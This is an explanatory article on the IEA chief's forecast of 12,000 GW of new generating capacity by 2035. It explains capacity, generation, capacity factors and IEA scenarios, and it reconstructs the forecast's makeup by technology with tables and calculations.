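# The IEA chief's forecast of 12,000 gigawatts of new power capacity

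## What Birol said, and the terms needed to understand it

In November 2026 Fatih Birol, executive director of the International Energy Agency (IEA), said that the world would add about 12,000 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity over the next ten years. It had added about 5,000 GW over the previous ten. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The forecast means adding an average of about 1,200 GW a year, up from about 500 GW. Birol was speaking to Fiona Harvey of The Guardian at COP31, the United Nations climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, and the newspaper published the interview on November 13.

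Birol attributed the growth to electric vehicles, data centers for artificial intelligence, and air conditioning. He also linked the forecast to a much larger claim that the world has left the age of coal, oil and gas and entered an "age of electricity". To judge the forecast or the claim, readers need to understand a few terms that news reports tend to use loosely.

### The IEA and its director

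Governments of oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, so that they could act together when supplies failed. The agency is based in Paris. Members that import oil must still keep emergency stocks, but the agency's work has long covered every fuel and electricity. Birol heads an agency that recommends policies as well as publishing statistics. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) states that the agency advocates policies for reliable, affordable and sustainable energy.

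The web page for the IEA's *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026) lists 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan, Germany and Turkey. Six more are joining, and another 14 are "association" countries, which cooperate with the agency without being members. China and India, the world's two largest users of coal, are association countries. Member governments fund the agency through dues that rise with the size of their economies, and governments and companies can also contribute voluntarily.

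Birol, a Turkish economist, joined the IEA in 1995. As its chief economist, he ran the World Energy Outlook (WEO), the agency's yearly report of long-term scenarios. He became executive director in 2015. The IEA released the 2026 edition of the Outlook on November 19, six days after the interview appeared, and Birol was probably drawing on its results in the interview.

### The interview and its retellings

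Other outlets retold the interview within a day, but they described the 12,000 GW figure differently. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026), in *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief*, reported that the world "was expected to add around 12,000GW in the next 10 years", which makes the figure a central expectation. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *МЭА* (2026) (the title begins with the Russian abbreviation for the IEA), reported that Birol gave 12,000 GW as the most conservative estimate. That wording makes the figure something like a minimum, so the real total could well be higher.

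Kommersant also reported Birol as saying that people would go on using oil and gas, and that electricity was becoming the dominant source of energy. So leaving the age of fossil fuels, as he describes it, does not mean giving them up. The IEA had used the slogan before, as the section heading "The Age of Electricity is here" in its World Energy Outlook 2025. When that edition came out, Fortune (2025) quoted Birol as saying that the growth in electricity consumption was no longer confined to emerging and developing economies.

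News reports can also drop qualifications. According to bdnews24, the IEA found that sales of electric cars *outside China* had risen by 60% over nine months. Kommersant applies the same 60% to electric car sales in general. China is the largest market, so the two claims differ greatly.

Birol gave the 12,000 GW figure while making a case for electrification, which doesn't make the figure wrong but is relevant to how much weight it gets. Governments in Antalya were debating a proposal that electricity should supply 35% of the world's final energy by 2035, and Birol argued in the interview that electrification helps energy security, national competitiveness and the climate. He blamed Britain's high electricity prices on its reliance on imported gas, bdnews24 reported, and recommended that the country build more renewable power at home.

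### Capacity and generation

Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment. A house's rooftop solar panels might have a capacity of 5 kilowatts (kW), which they reach around noon on a clear day and rarely at other times.

Generation is the electricity a plant produces over a period. Over a year, the same panels might produce 6,600 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills.

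Capacity factor connects the two. It is a plant's actual output over a year divided by what the plant would make if it ran at full power all year. Panels that gave 5 kW through all 8,760 hours of the year would make 43,800 kWh, so an actual output of 6,600 kWh is a capacity factor of about 15%.

A country's capacity is usually measured in gigawatts and its generation in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. One gigawatt running at full power all year generates 8.76 TWh. A nuclear plant with a capacity factor of 90% generates about 7.9 TWh a year from each gigawatt, and a solar farm at 15% generates about 1.3 TWh.

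This is why it matters that some reports switch from one term to the other. bdnews24 reported that Birol told The Guardian global electricity generation would grow more than twice as much in the next decade as in the last, but the totals it then gave, 5,000 GW and 12,000 GW, are capacity. "More than twice" is correct for capacity, since 12,000 is 2.4 times 5,000, but it may not be correct for generation. Suppose a country builds 10 GW of plants in one decade, many of them coal and nuclear, with an average capacity factor of 50%. In the next decade it builds 24 GW, mostly solar and wind, with an average of 25%. The new capacity is 2.4 times as large, but the first group of plants generates 43.8 TWh a year and the second 52.6 TWh, only 1.2 times as much. These capacity factors are invented for the example, but solar and wind do tend to have lower ones than coal and nuclear. Kommersant gave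 the comparison in terms of capacity.

*Electricity demand to grow rapidly in 'new era' for energy, says IEA*, an article in the solar trade publication PV Tech, makes the same mistake when it says solar power adds "over 600TWh of new capacity annually". A terawatt-hour measures an amount of electricity, not capacity. The article earlier gives 600 TWh as the yearly growth in solar output, and that must be the meaning here too.

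The word "added" is also ambiguous. It can mean gross additions, which count all the capacity that companies build, or net additions, which subtract the capacity they retire. If a country opens 10 GW of solar farms and closes 4 GW of coal plants, its gross additions are 10 GW and its net additions are 6 GW. Gross additions better indicate how much work factories and builders will have, while net additions better indicate how much the world's total capacity will grow.

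Neither bdnews24 nor Kommersant specifies which kind Birol meant. In the Russian version, capacity *grew* by 5,000 GW and will grow by a further 12,000 GW, which suggests net additions. The English "added" could mean either. The Russian version paraphrases an interview in English, so the wording alone doesn't settle the question.

### Primary, final and useful energy

Birol also said in the interview that "global electricity demand is growing three times faster than total energy demand." The term "total energy" is ambiguous because analysts count energy at three different stages.

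Primary energy is energy as it enters the system, such as the coal that goes into a power plant's furnace. Final energy is energy as users receive it, such as gasoline at the pump or electricity at the socket. Useful energy is the heat, cooling, motion or light that users get after the losses in their own equipment, such as the heat in a pot of tea.

An electric kettle in a town that runs on coal power shows the difference between primary, final and useful energy. A typical coal plant turns a little over a third of the energy in its coal into electricity and loses the rest as waste heat, and the power lines lose a little more. Delivering 1 kWh of final energy to the kitchen socket therefore takes nearly 3 kWh of primary energy from coal. The kettle then loses some heat to the air and its casing, so perhaps 0.85 kWh reaches the water as useful energy.

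The choice of stage matters most when people switch from burning fuel to using electricity. A gasoline engine turns about a quarter of the energy in its fuel into motion, while an electric car turns most of its electricity into motion. A driver who switches to an electric car and travels as far as before uses the same amount of useful energy but less than half as much final energy. Air conditioners and heat pumps move heat instead of making it, and can move three or more units of heat for each unit of electricity. The IEA said in the World Energy Outlook 2025 that a more electrified world needs less energy for the same services because it avoids the waste heat of combustion. Electricity's share of final energy therefore tends to understate its share of useful energy.

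Evans (2026) reported in the climate publication Carbon Brief that the 2026 edition of the agency's Outlook is the first to focus strongly on useful energy, the last of these measures, and that some commentators regard the change as a major breakthrough.

The usual measure, though, is still electricity's share of the world's final energy, which the IEA put at 21% in the 2025 edition. bdnews24 rounded this up to about a quarter of global energy needs and added that fossil fuels supply the remaining three-quarters. That mixes the energy delivered to users with the fuels used to produce it. Coal and gas generate much of the electricity, and some of the other three-quarters comes from wood, biofuel and other non-fossil sources.

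### Scenarios and forecasts

In the World Energy Outlook, the IEA publishes several scenarios, each produced by running a model of the world's energy system with different assumptions. *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook*, from the think tank International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), explains that all the scenarios start from the same account of the present. They differ in their assumptions about policy and technology. The 2026 edition has the same three main scenarios as the 2025 one.

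- **Current Policies Scenario.** The IEA counts only policies that are already in law or in force.
- **Stated Policies Scenario.** The IEA adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. It does not take for granted that governments will meet their targets.
- **Net Zero Scenario.** The IEA starts from a goal, net zero emissions in 2050 and warming of 1.5°C in 2100, and works backward to what would have to happen. By Evans's account of the 2026 edition, warming in this scenario reaches 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades before it comes down.

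The IEA calls the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios "exploratory", meaning that its modelers set the starting conditions and see what results. The Net Zero Scenario is "normative" because the modelers fix its end point in advance.

The two exploratory scenarios differ in how easily new technology spreads, as well as in which policies they include. In the 2025 edition, the IEA assumed higher barriers to new technologies in the Current Policies Scenario and called it "cautious" about how quickly they are adopted. Evans objects that the scenario amounts to assuming that every government abandons its announced plans. The scenario had been absent from the Outlook for some years. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an article on the 2025 edition, treated its return as part of a major shift in emphasis, because oil and gas demand keeps rising for decades in the scenario.

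None of the press accounts names the scenario behind the 12,000 GW, but two details weakly suggest the Current Policies Scenario. The phrase about the most conservative estimate would suit it, and Birol's "three times faster" is closer to its figures than to those of the Stated Policies Scenario. In the 2025 edition, electricity demand rises by about 40% by 2035 in both exploratory scenarios, while total energy demand rises by 15% under current policies and 8% under stated policies. Electricity therefore grows about 2.7 times as fast as total energy in the first scenario and 5 times as fast in the second. Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little between the two editions, so the comparison should roughly hold. The evidence is weak because Birol spoke in the present tense and may have meant the last few years, and "conservative" may have been only a figure of speech.

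Whichever scenario it was, the IEA would not call the result a forecast. The reason it gives is that there is "no single storyline about the future of energy". A forecast is a judgment of what is most likely to happen, whereas a scenario works out how much capacity the world would build if governments adopted certain policies and technologies spread at a certain speed. The IEA doesn't assign probabilities to these assumptions, and much depends on decisions that its own readers, the energy ministries, have yet to make. The agency does publish forecasts, but over shorter periods. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, for example, forecasts that renewable generation will grow by 8% a year.

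The word "expected" in the reports of the interview is therefore stronger than the Outlook supports. Perhaps Birol personally expects one of the scenarios to happen, or perhaps he or the newspaper left out the scenario's conditions. If the figure comes from the Current Policies Scenario, it is still not a true minimum, because a recession could cut demand and governments can repeal existing laws. The IEA revises its scenarios quickly after such changes. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, it lowered its projection of US renewable capacity in 2035, under stated policies, by 30%.

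## What the 5,000 GW and the 12,000 GW are made of

The accounts of the interview don't include a breakdown by technology, which would help show which scenario Birol had in mind. They also don't make clear whether he counted batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. But published figures on recent construction and the IEA's forecasts are enough to roughly reconstruct both totals, and they make the jump from 5,000 GW to 12,000 GW look smaller. If batteries count, companies added about 1,000 GW in 2025 alone, so most of the acceleration has already happened.

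### The last ten years

At the end of 2015 the world had roughly 6,400 GW of generating capacity. By the end of 2025 it had around 11,000 GW, including batteries. Adding 12,000 GW by 2035 would mean building more capacity in ten years than exists today.

Solar power makes up about half of the 5,000 GW. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*, solar capacity reached around 2,800 GW at the end of 2025, the most of any technology. Ten years earlier it was a little over 200 GW. The table below gives approximate gross additions. Only the solar row is based directly on the IEA's total. The others are rounded estimates, and those for coal and gas could each be off by about 100 GW.

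| Technology | Approximate gross additions, 2016–2025 (GW) |
|---|---|
| Solar | 2,600 |
| Wind | 850 |
| Coal | 650 |
| Gas | 500 |
| Batteries | 270 |
| Hydropower, including pumped storage | 200 |
| Nuclear | 60 |
| Bioenergy, geothermal and other | 60 |
| **Total** | **about 5,200** |

The renewable rows add up to about 3,700 GW, and a separate figure supports that total. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* forecasts 4,770 GW of new renewable capacity for 2026 to 2031, about 57% more than in 2020 to 2025. Dividing 4,770 by 1.57 gives about 3,040 GW for the earlier period. That leaves about 670 GW of the total for 2016 to 2019, or about 170 GW a year, which is close to what companies were building at the time.

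Without batteries, the gross total is about 4,900 GW. Net additions are lower because owners closed perhaps 500 to 600 GW of plants during the decade, mostly old coal plants. The net total is therefore around 4,650 GW with batteries and 4,400 GW without. Birol's "about 5,000" fits gross additions best, although the net figure with batteries could also round to 5,000. The past decade's figures slightly favor the gross reading, despite the hint of net additions in Kommersant's wording, and give almost no evidence of whether Birol counted batteries.

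The totals also depend on how statisticians measure a solar farm's capacity. The IEA counts the combined power of the panels, while China's government counts the power of the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. Developers usually install more panels than the inverters can handle at full power, because panels seldom reach it. For 2024, China's energy administration reported 277 GW of new solar capacity, while the IEA's figures imply about 330 GW. If every country used the Chinese method, the total for the past decade would fall by a few hundred gigawatts, and the total for the next decade by perhaps a thousand.

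### Today's pace

The average of 500 GW a year hides a steep rise. About four-fifths of the decade's renewable capacity came in the last six years.

| Period | Solar (GW a year) | Wind (GW a year) | All renewables (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 550 | about 115 | about 690 |
| 2025 | just over 600 | about 160 | 800 |
| 2026–2031, IEA forecast | about 600 | not given | about 795 |

A few months after 2024 ended, the IEA put that year's new solar capacity at 553 GW (PV Tech, *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*). Its figure for 2025 was 605 GW (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). According to the IEA, 2025 was the 23rd year in a row in which renewables set a record.

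Other kinds of plant add to the 2025 total. *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Rystad Energy, estimates that renewables made up 89% of the new gigawatts that year. If the IEA's 800 GW was 89% of the total, the total was about 900 GW. Adding the roughly 110 GW of batteries installed in 2025 brings it to about 1,010 GW. This calculation mixes two organizations' data, and Rystad may have treated batteries differently, so the result could easily be 50 GW too high or too low.

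The forecast average of 1,200 GW a year is thus about a fifth above the 2025 pace with batteries included, and about a third above it without them. If additions grow from a level A in 2025 at a constant annual rate g, the total for 2026 to 2035 is A × [(1+g) + (1+g)² + … + (1+g)¹⁰]. For the total to reach 12,000 GW, g has to be about 3% if A is 1,010 GW (with batteries), or about 5% if A is 900 GW (without them). Renewable additions grew by 16% in 2025, so neither rate is high by recent standards.

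But the IEA does not expect even that much growth in the next few years. In its latest forecast, renewable additions dip in 2026 and average 795 GW a year through 2031, no more than in 2025. Solar additions are also flat, at 3,600 GW over the six years, or 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). There is no full-year count for 2026 yet. A year earlier, the IEA forecast that solar additions would fall from almost 600 GW in 2025 to a little over 500 GW in 2026.

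If coal, gas and nuclear plants together add 150 GW a year and batteries add 135 GW a year, renewables would have to supply 9,150 of the 12,000 GW. If renewables add only 4,770 GW by the end of 2031, they would have to add almost 4,400 GW from 2032 to 2035. That is about 1,100 GW a year, nearly 40% more than their average annual additions through 2031.

How ambitious the 12,000 GW figure is depends more on batteries than on solar panels. If battery additions grow faster, by 15% a year from 110 GW, they total about 2,570 GW over the decade. Renewables then need to add only about 790 GW a year after 2031, which is the pace they have already reached.

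EconoTimes' *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal* (2026) reports that the IEA's main case has renewable capacity reaching 9,710 GW in 2030, short of governments' 2023 pledge to triple capacity by then. The IEA's faster "accelerated case" reaches the tripled level in 2031. Hannam's *Chart of the Day* (2026) recounts the IEA's record of underestimating solar, so the main case may be too low.

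### Why solar leads

Solar panels are small, identical products that factories make by the hundreds of millions, and manufacturers have learned to make them more cheaply as they have made more. By a common estimate, the price of panels falls by about 20% each time the world's cumulative capacity doubles. Growth from a little over 200 GW to 2,800 GW is about 3.6 doublings, which at that rate cuts the price to about 45% of where it started (0.8^3.6). Another 6,500 GW by 2035 would be about 1.7 more doublings and would cut the price by a further third. The costs of land, labor, wiring and grid connections don't follow the same curve, so the cost of a whole solar farm falls more slowly.

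Manufacturers can already produce well over 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, far more than buyers install, so an average of 650 GW of new solar a year would require no new panel factories. Gas turbine makers, by contrast, already have three years of orders to fill. Most of the panel factories are in China, and the surplus has pushed prices so low that many manufacturers lose money. Rystad Energy expects China to keep its advantage in cost and scale, although some production is moving to other countries.

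Construction speed matters as much as price. An installer can put panels on a roof in a few days, and a developer with a permit and a grid connection can build a large solar farm in about a year. A gas plant takes several years and a nuclear plant often takes ten. A solar farm can also start selling electricity from finished rows while crews build the rest. The IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* attributes solar's lead to low costs, faster permitting and broad public acceptance. Wind developers face supply problems, rising costs and slow permits.

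Households and businesses can also buy solar panels without waiting for a power company. In the IEA's *Renewable electricity*, these small systems account for 42% of the growth in solar capacity. High electricity prices have encouraged people to install them, and so have unreliable grids, notably in South Africa and Pakistan. The IEA reports that Pakistan added around 10 GW in 2025, almost all of it in small systems. Thirty countries installed more than 1 GW of solar that year, nearly twice as many as in 2020.

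Wind is growing too, from a smaller base. The IEA expected wind capacity to nearly double by 2030, to more than 2,000 GW. Hydropower accounts for only about 3% of new renewable capacity to 2030 in the same forecast, although it still generates more electricity than solar. Solar ranks higher by capacity than by generation because it has a low capacity factor.

Solar panels all produce at midday, so once a country has many of them, the midday price of electricity drops and each new solar farm earns less. In the 2025 edition of the Outlook, pv magazine reported, yearly solar additions under current policies stall at about their 2024 level, largely because the output is hard for grids to absorb. Batteries ease the problem. By 2035, a solar farm with four hours of battery storage is more competitive in the major markets than one without, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends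 to create opportunities for solar*.

### China's share and its slowdown

China built nearly 500 of the 800 GW of renewable capacity that the world added in 2025. It installed nearly 370 GW of solar, about three-fifths of the world total, and 117 GW of wind, almost three-quarters. The European Union added about 85 GW of renewables, and the United States added 49 GW. India commissioned almost 50 GW of solar and 6 GW of wind.

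A change in Chinese pricing rules distorted the timing of solar installations in 2025. Until the end of May, the owners of a new solar or wind farm could count on a fixed price for many years. From June they had to compete in auctions. The IEA found that developers hurried to finish solar farms before the deadline, then slowed down in the second half. Wood Mackenzie's *Global solar* also reports far fewer installations in those months. Wind additions, however, kept rising through the autumn, as Chinese companies finished very large projects outside the auction scheme.

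The 370 GW therefore probably includes some solar farms that developers would otherwise have finished in 2026, which at least partly explains the dip that the IEA forecasts for this year. The IEA also expects a longer-term effect. In October 2025 it lowered its forecast for China to 2030 by 5%, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* (2025). The Chinese market is so large that this came to more than 129 GW. The agency cut its US solar forecast by almost 40%, or about 140 GW.

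China's official target implies a much sharper slowdown. The government aims for 3,600 GW of wind and solar by 2035, and by its own count it had roughly 1,800 GW at the end of 2025. Reaching the target would take about 180 GW a year, less than half of what China added in 2025. But the target is a poor guide to what Chinese companies will build, since China passed its previous target, 1,200 GW by 2030, in 2024.

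The world seems unlikely to add 12,000 GW in a decade unless China keeps building at close to its present rate. If China's renewable additions fell by half, to 250 GW a year, the rest of the world would have to add 550 GW a year to hold the global total at 800 GW. It added about 300 GW in 2025. India's additions rose by almost 60% that year, and additions doubled in both sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East and North Africa, but those two regions added only around 12 GW each. US additions fell by 10%.

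### Batteries, gas plants and reactors

Companies installed roughly 110 GW of batteries in 2025, more than the gas-fired capacity added in any single year, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). A battery's capacity in gigawatts is the maximum rate at which it can deliver energy, not how long it can do so. A 1 GW battery that lasts four hours at full power holds 4 gigawatt-hours and must then be recharged.

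Battery owners charge their batteries at midday, when solar power is plentiful and cheap, and sell the electricity in the evening at a higher price. Rystad Energy reports that this trade has become the main source of income for batteries in mature markets such as Australia, and that the cost of battery storage has halved in five years. The market grew by an average of 90% a year over five years, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, so the 15% a year used in the calculation above would be a severe slowdown.

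Strictly speaking, batteries don't belong in a total of "electricity generation capacity", the phrase used in the English report of the interview, but the IEA's tables include them. The *World Energy Outlook 2025* figures republished by the data site Bayesian Energy list battery storage under installed power capacity. Subtracting the IEA's total for 2025 from its total for 2035 would therefore count batteries too. The totals also include pumped storage plants, which pump water uphill and later release it through turbines, as part of hydropower.

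Gas is having a revival, particularly in the United States, where data center developers want power that doesn't depend on the weather. Turbine makers already have orders for much of their production to 2028 and beyond. But the effect on the 12,000 GW is limited. The gas industry has never built 110 GW in a year, and even if it built that much every year, it would add 1,100 GW over the decade, or about 9% of the total.

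Nuclear power's share is smaller still. Construction began on more than 12 GW of reactors in 2025, which the IEA presents as a sign of new momentum in several regions. That is about 1% of the capacity the world would have to add in an average year. Reactors also take so long to build that most of those started after about 2030 will open too late to count toward the forecast. Reactors have high capacity factors, so they would provide a larger share of the new electricity than of the new capacity.

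### Which scenario comes closest

The scenarios can be tested using the 2025 edition of the World Energy Outlook. It should be a rough stand-in for the 2026 edition, since Evans found little change in the main scenarios a year later. TaiyangNews reported that under current policies, solar additions average 540 GW a year to 2035 and battery additions around 135 GW. Together they would add 6,750 GW over ten years. To reach 12,000 GW, all other technologies would have to supply the remaining 5,250 GW, or 525 GW a year.

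They almost certainly couldn't. Wind additions reached a record of about 160 GW in 2025, and gas has never added 110 GW in a year. Even if wind added 160 GW and gas 110 GW every year, coal, hydropower, nuclear and the rest would have to add 255 GW a year, about two and a half times their average over the past decade. The Current Policies Scenario of 2025 therefore falls well short of 12,000 GW, even counting gross additions and batteries.

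The Stated Policies Scenario comes closer. Its yearly solar additions reach about 650 GW, and Evans reported that between 2024 and 2035 the use of solar energy rises by 344%, wind by 178% and nuclear by 39%. Applying those percentages to today's capacity gives only a rough total for 2026 to 2035, because newer wind turbines produce more from each gigawatt and capacity can therefore grow more slowly than output.

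| Technology | Approximate additions under stated policies, 2026–2035 (GW) |
|---|---|
| Solar | 6,000–7,000 |
| Wind | 1,500–1,800 |
| Batteries | at least 1,350 |
| Coal and gas, gross | about 1,500 |
| Hydropower and other renewables | about 300 |
| Nuclear | about 150 |
| **Total** | **10,800–12,100** |

The battery row uses the current-policies figure as a minimum, since batteries should spread at least as fast under stated policies. The coal and gas row is a guess based on 150 GW a year, somewhat above the average for the past decade. The top of the range reaches 12,000 GW, but falls to about 10,750 GW without batteries. Subtracting the plants that will close would also bring it below 12,000 GW, probably by several hundred gigawatts.

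The best match is therefore the Stated Policies Scenario, with gross additions and batteries included. This conflicts with the phrase "most conservative estimate" and with Birol's "three times faster", which both pointed weakly to the Current Policies Scenario. The arithmetic is better evidence than the wording, but it relies on the older edition, and that edition's battery figures are the ones most likely to be out of date. Companies installed 110 GW of batteries in 2025, already close to the 135 GW a year that the IEA had assumed for the whole decade. If the 2026 edition has 2,570 GW of batteries under current policies and 600 GW of solar a year, the other technologies would need to add only about 340 GW a year to reach 12,000 GW. That is possible if wind stays near its record, so Birol could have been quoting the Current Policies Scenario.

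The Net Zero Scenario would also reach 12,000 GW, because it requires renewable capacity to triple by 2030, but it is not a conservative estimate.

It is unknown how much of Birol's figure is batteries, but the share could be anywhere from zero to more than a fifth. If he left them out, the world would have to build power plants a third faster than in 2025 to reach 12,000 GW. If he included 2,570 GW of them, the plants come to about 9,400 GW, or 940 GW a year, only slightly more than companies built in 2025.

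## How much electricity the new capacity could produce

The 12,000 GW could generate about 18,900 TWh a year. That is about 1.7 times what the past decade's additions can generate, although the capacity is about 2.3 times as large. Generation increases less than capacity because solar panels, which have a low capacity factor, and batteries, which generate nothing, make up a larger share of the new capacity. These totals are independent estimates, not IEA figures, and combine published data with the approximate mix of technologies under stated policies.

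### Capacity factors by technology

A plant's yearly output depends on its capacity and its capacity factor:

TWh a year = GW × 8.76 × capacity factor

The same formula gives a technology's average capacity factor when its output and capacity are known. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), a report from the energy think tank Ember, puts the world's solar output in 2025 at 2,778 TWh. Solar capacity grew by 511 GW, or 27.2%, that year, according to *Renewable capacity highlights 2025* (2026) from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). So it rose from about 1,880 GW to 2,390 GW, averaging about 2,135 GW over the year. Running at full power all year, that much capacity would produce 18,700 TWh, so the capacity factor was about 15%.

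| Technology | Average capacity factor, 2025 | Yearly output of 1,000 GW (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 15% | 1,310 |
| Wind | 25% | 2,190 |
| Hydropower | 38% | 3,330 |
| Gas | about 40% | about 3,500 |
| Coal | about 55% | about 4,800 |
| Nuclear | 80% | 7,010 |

The wind and hydropower figures come from the same kind of calculation. Ember's *World* puts hydropower at 14% of world generation and nuclear at 8.9%, and the table bases their output on these shares. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, counts 401 GW of operating nuclear capacity. The coal and gas capacity factors assume fleets of about 2,200 GW and 1,950 GW. These are rounded estimates, so the capacity factors could be off by a few percentage points.

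Sunlight limits a solar farm's output, but a gas plant's owner decides when to run it, usually when the price of electricity covers the cost of the fuel. Gas plants could produce far more than they do if the world needed the electricity. Nuclear fuel is cheap compared with building a reactor, so operators run reactors for as much of the year as they can.

The solar capacity factor needs adjusting before it can apply to Birol's forecast, because the IEA counts more solar capacity than IRENA does. The IEA's total for the end of 2025 is about 2,800 GW, some 400 GW higher than IRENA's. Dividing the same electricity output by the larger capacity gives a lower capacity factor, about 13%.

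New plants can do better than the existing average. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports capacity factors of 16% for solar, 36% for onshore wind, 41% for offshore wind and 43% for hydropower at plants that opened that year. Newer wind turbines capture more energy in light winds because they have longer blades and taller towers. But the world's wind output hasn't yet risen to match. Average wind capacity in operation grew by about 137 GW between 2024 and 2025, while output grew by 205 TWh, a capacity factor of only 17% for the increase. Part of the reason is that wind speeds were below average in 2025, particularly in Europe, according to the IEA. Still, 25% seems a safer assumption for wind than 36% over the next decade.

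### The two decades compared

The next table applies these capacity factors to the additions of both decades: 13% for solar, 25% for wind, 48% for coal and gas together, 40% for hydropower and other renewables, and 80% for nuclear. The additions for 2026 to 2035 are the midpoints of the stated-policies ranges, plus an assumed 1,900 GW of batteries, which brings the total to 12,000 GW.

| Technology | Added 2016–2025 (GW) | Possible output (TWh a year) | Added 2026–2035 (GW) | Possible output (TWh a year) |
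|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2,600 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 7,400 |
| Wind | 850 | 1,900 | 1,650 | 3,600 |
| Coal and gas | 1,150 | 4,800 | 1,500 | 6,300 |
| Hydropower and other renewables | 260 | 900 | 300 | 1,050 |
| Nuclear | 60 | 400 | 150 | 1,050 |
| Batteries | 270 | 0 | 1,900 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5,190** | **11,000** | **12,000** | **19,400** |

The average capacity factor falls from about 24% for the past decade's additions to 18.5% for the next decade's. Batteries return only about 85% to 90% of the electricity they take in, so if 1,900 GW of them discharged for four hours on most days, they would lose a few hundred terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Rounding the average down to 18% allows for this loss and gives the total of 18,900 TWh.

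Coal and gas plants account for an eighth of the new capacity but almost a third of its possible output. This part of the estimate is weak because many new gas plants, and some new coal plants, may run mainly as backup. At a capacity factor of 30%, the new coal and gas plants together would produce about 3,900 TWh instead of 6,300 TWh.

The estimate for renewables may also be a little high. The table implies that their output grows by about 1,200 TWh a year on average, while the IEA forecasts about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030. Most of the difference is probably because the IEA expects construction through 2030 to be slower than the ten-year average needed to reach 12,000 GW.

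### Comparison with the growth in demand

World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. The agency forecasts growth of 3.6% a year through 2030. If that rate continued until 2035, consumption would rise by about 12,100 TWh:

28,600 × (1.036¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 12,100

To supply that much, the 12,000 GW would need an average capacity factor of only 11.5%, lower than that of solar panels alone. If demand grew by 3% a year, as it did in 2025, consumption would rise by about 9,800 TWh, and the capacity factor needed would be 9.4%. The 40% rise by 2035 in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* for 2025 is between these two increases, at about 10,300 TWh, or 3.1% a year, counting from 2025.

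Only part of a new plant's output serves new demand, so the forecast additions may not be as far above what the world needs as they first appear.

Some of the electricity that the new plants generate will never reach users. World generation in 2025 was about 31,700 TWh by Ember's data, roughly 10% more than the IEA's figure for consumption. Most of the gap is electricity that power lines lose as heat or that power stations use themselves, though differences between the two datasets may account for some of it. Some new plants will also replace old ones. If owners retire 550 GW of coal and gas plants by 2035, about as much as they closed in the past decade, and those plants had an average capacity factor of 45%, the world will lose about 2,200 TWh of generation a year. Grid operators also sometimes order solar and wind farms to cut their output, a practice called curtailment, because the lines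 are full or no one needs the electricity.

The rest of the new output would let existing coal and gas plants run less. The table shows how the 18,900 TWh might divide at each rate of demand growth, assuming for illustration that 5% of the new solar and wind output goes unused.

| Where the output goes | Demand grows 3% a year (TWh) | Demand grows 3.6% a year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| New consumption | 9,800 | 12,100 |
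| Line losses and power stations' own use | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Replacing retired plants | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Curtailment | 550 | 550 |
| Existing coal and gas plants running less | 5,250 | 2,750 |
| **Total** | **18,900** | **18,900** |

The new coal and gas plants would burn fuel too, so the last row isn't a forecast of how much total coal and gas use will fall. Generation from new and old coal and gas plants together would fall by about 7% if demand grew by 3% a year and rise by about 8% if it grew by 3.6%.

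The past decade shows a similar gap between what new plants could produce and how much generation grew. According to Fulghum and colleagues, demand grew by an average of 2.7% a year, so generation rose by about 7,400 TWh between 2015 and 2025. That is about two-thirds of the 11,000 TWh or so that the plants added over that period could produce. If the same fraction held for the next decade, generation would rise by about 12,700 TWh, enough for consumption to grow by about 3.4% a year. The 12,000 GW is therefore roughly in line with the IEA's demand outlook.

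The claim in bdnews24 that generation will grow more than twice as much in the next decade as in the last is probably true only of capacity. If consumption grows by 3% a year, generation would have to rise by 10,900 TWh over the decade to meet the extra demand and cover losses. If consumption grows by 3.6% a year, generation would have to rise by 13,400 TWh. These increases are about 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the past decade. For generation to grow twice as much, consumption would have to grow by about 3.9% a year. Such growth is possible, since the IEA forecasts 3.8% for 2027, but it would have to last for a decade.

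The comparison is sensitive to the average capacity factor, since each percentage point changes annual output by about 1,050 TWh. If new wind turbines reached 36% instead of 25%, the total would rise by about 1,600 TWh. Whether Birol counted batteries matters more. If he left them out and all 12,000 GW were power plants in the same proportions, they could produce about 23,000 TWh. If his figure is net of retirements, the new plants would have about 2,200 TWh more to spare, because he would already have subtracted the closed plants.

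### Firm capacity

Yearly totals don't show when the electricity is produced. In much of northern Europe, demand is highest on winter evenings, when people come home, cook and turn up the heating after the sun has set. Gas plants can run at that hour, unlike solar panels. At noon in June, the grid may already have more solar power than it can use, so another gigawatt of panels would add little value.

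Market prices reflect the difference. The IEA reports that the gap between midday and evening prices reached $600 per megawatt-hour (60 cents per kilowatt-hour) in several markets during the European heatwaves of June 2026. In Spain, wholesale prices were below zero, meaning that power plants paid buyers to take their electricity, in 17% of hours in the first half of the year, up from 10% in 2025.

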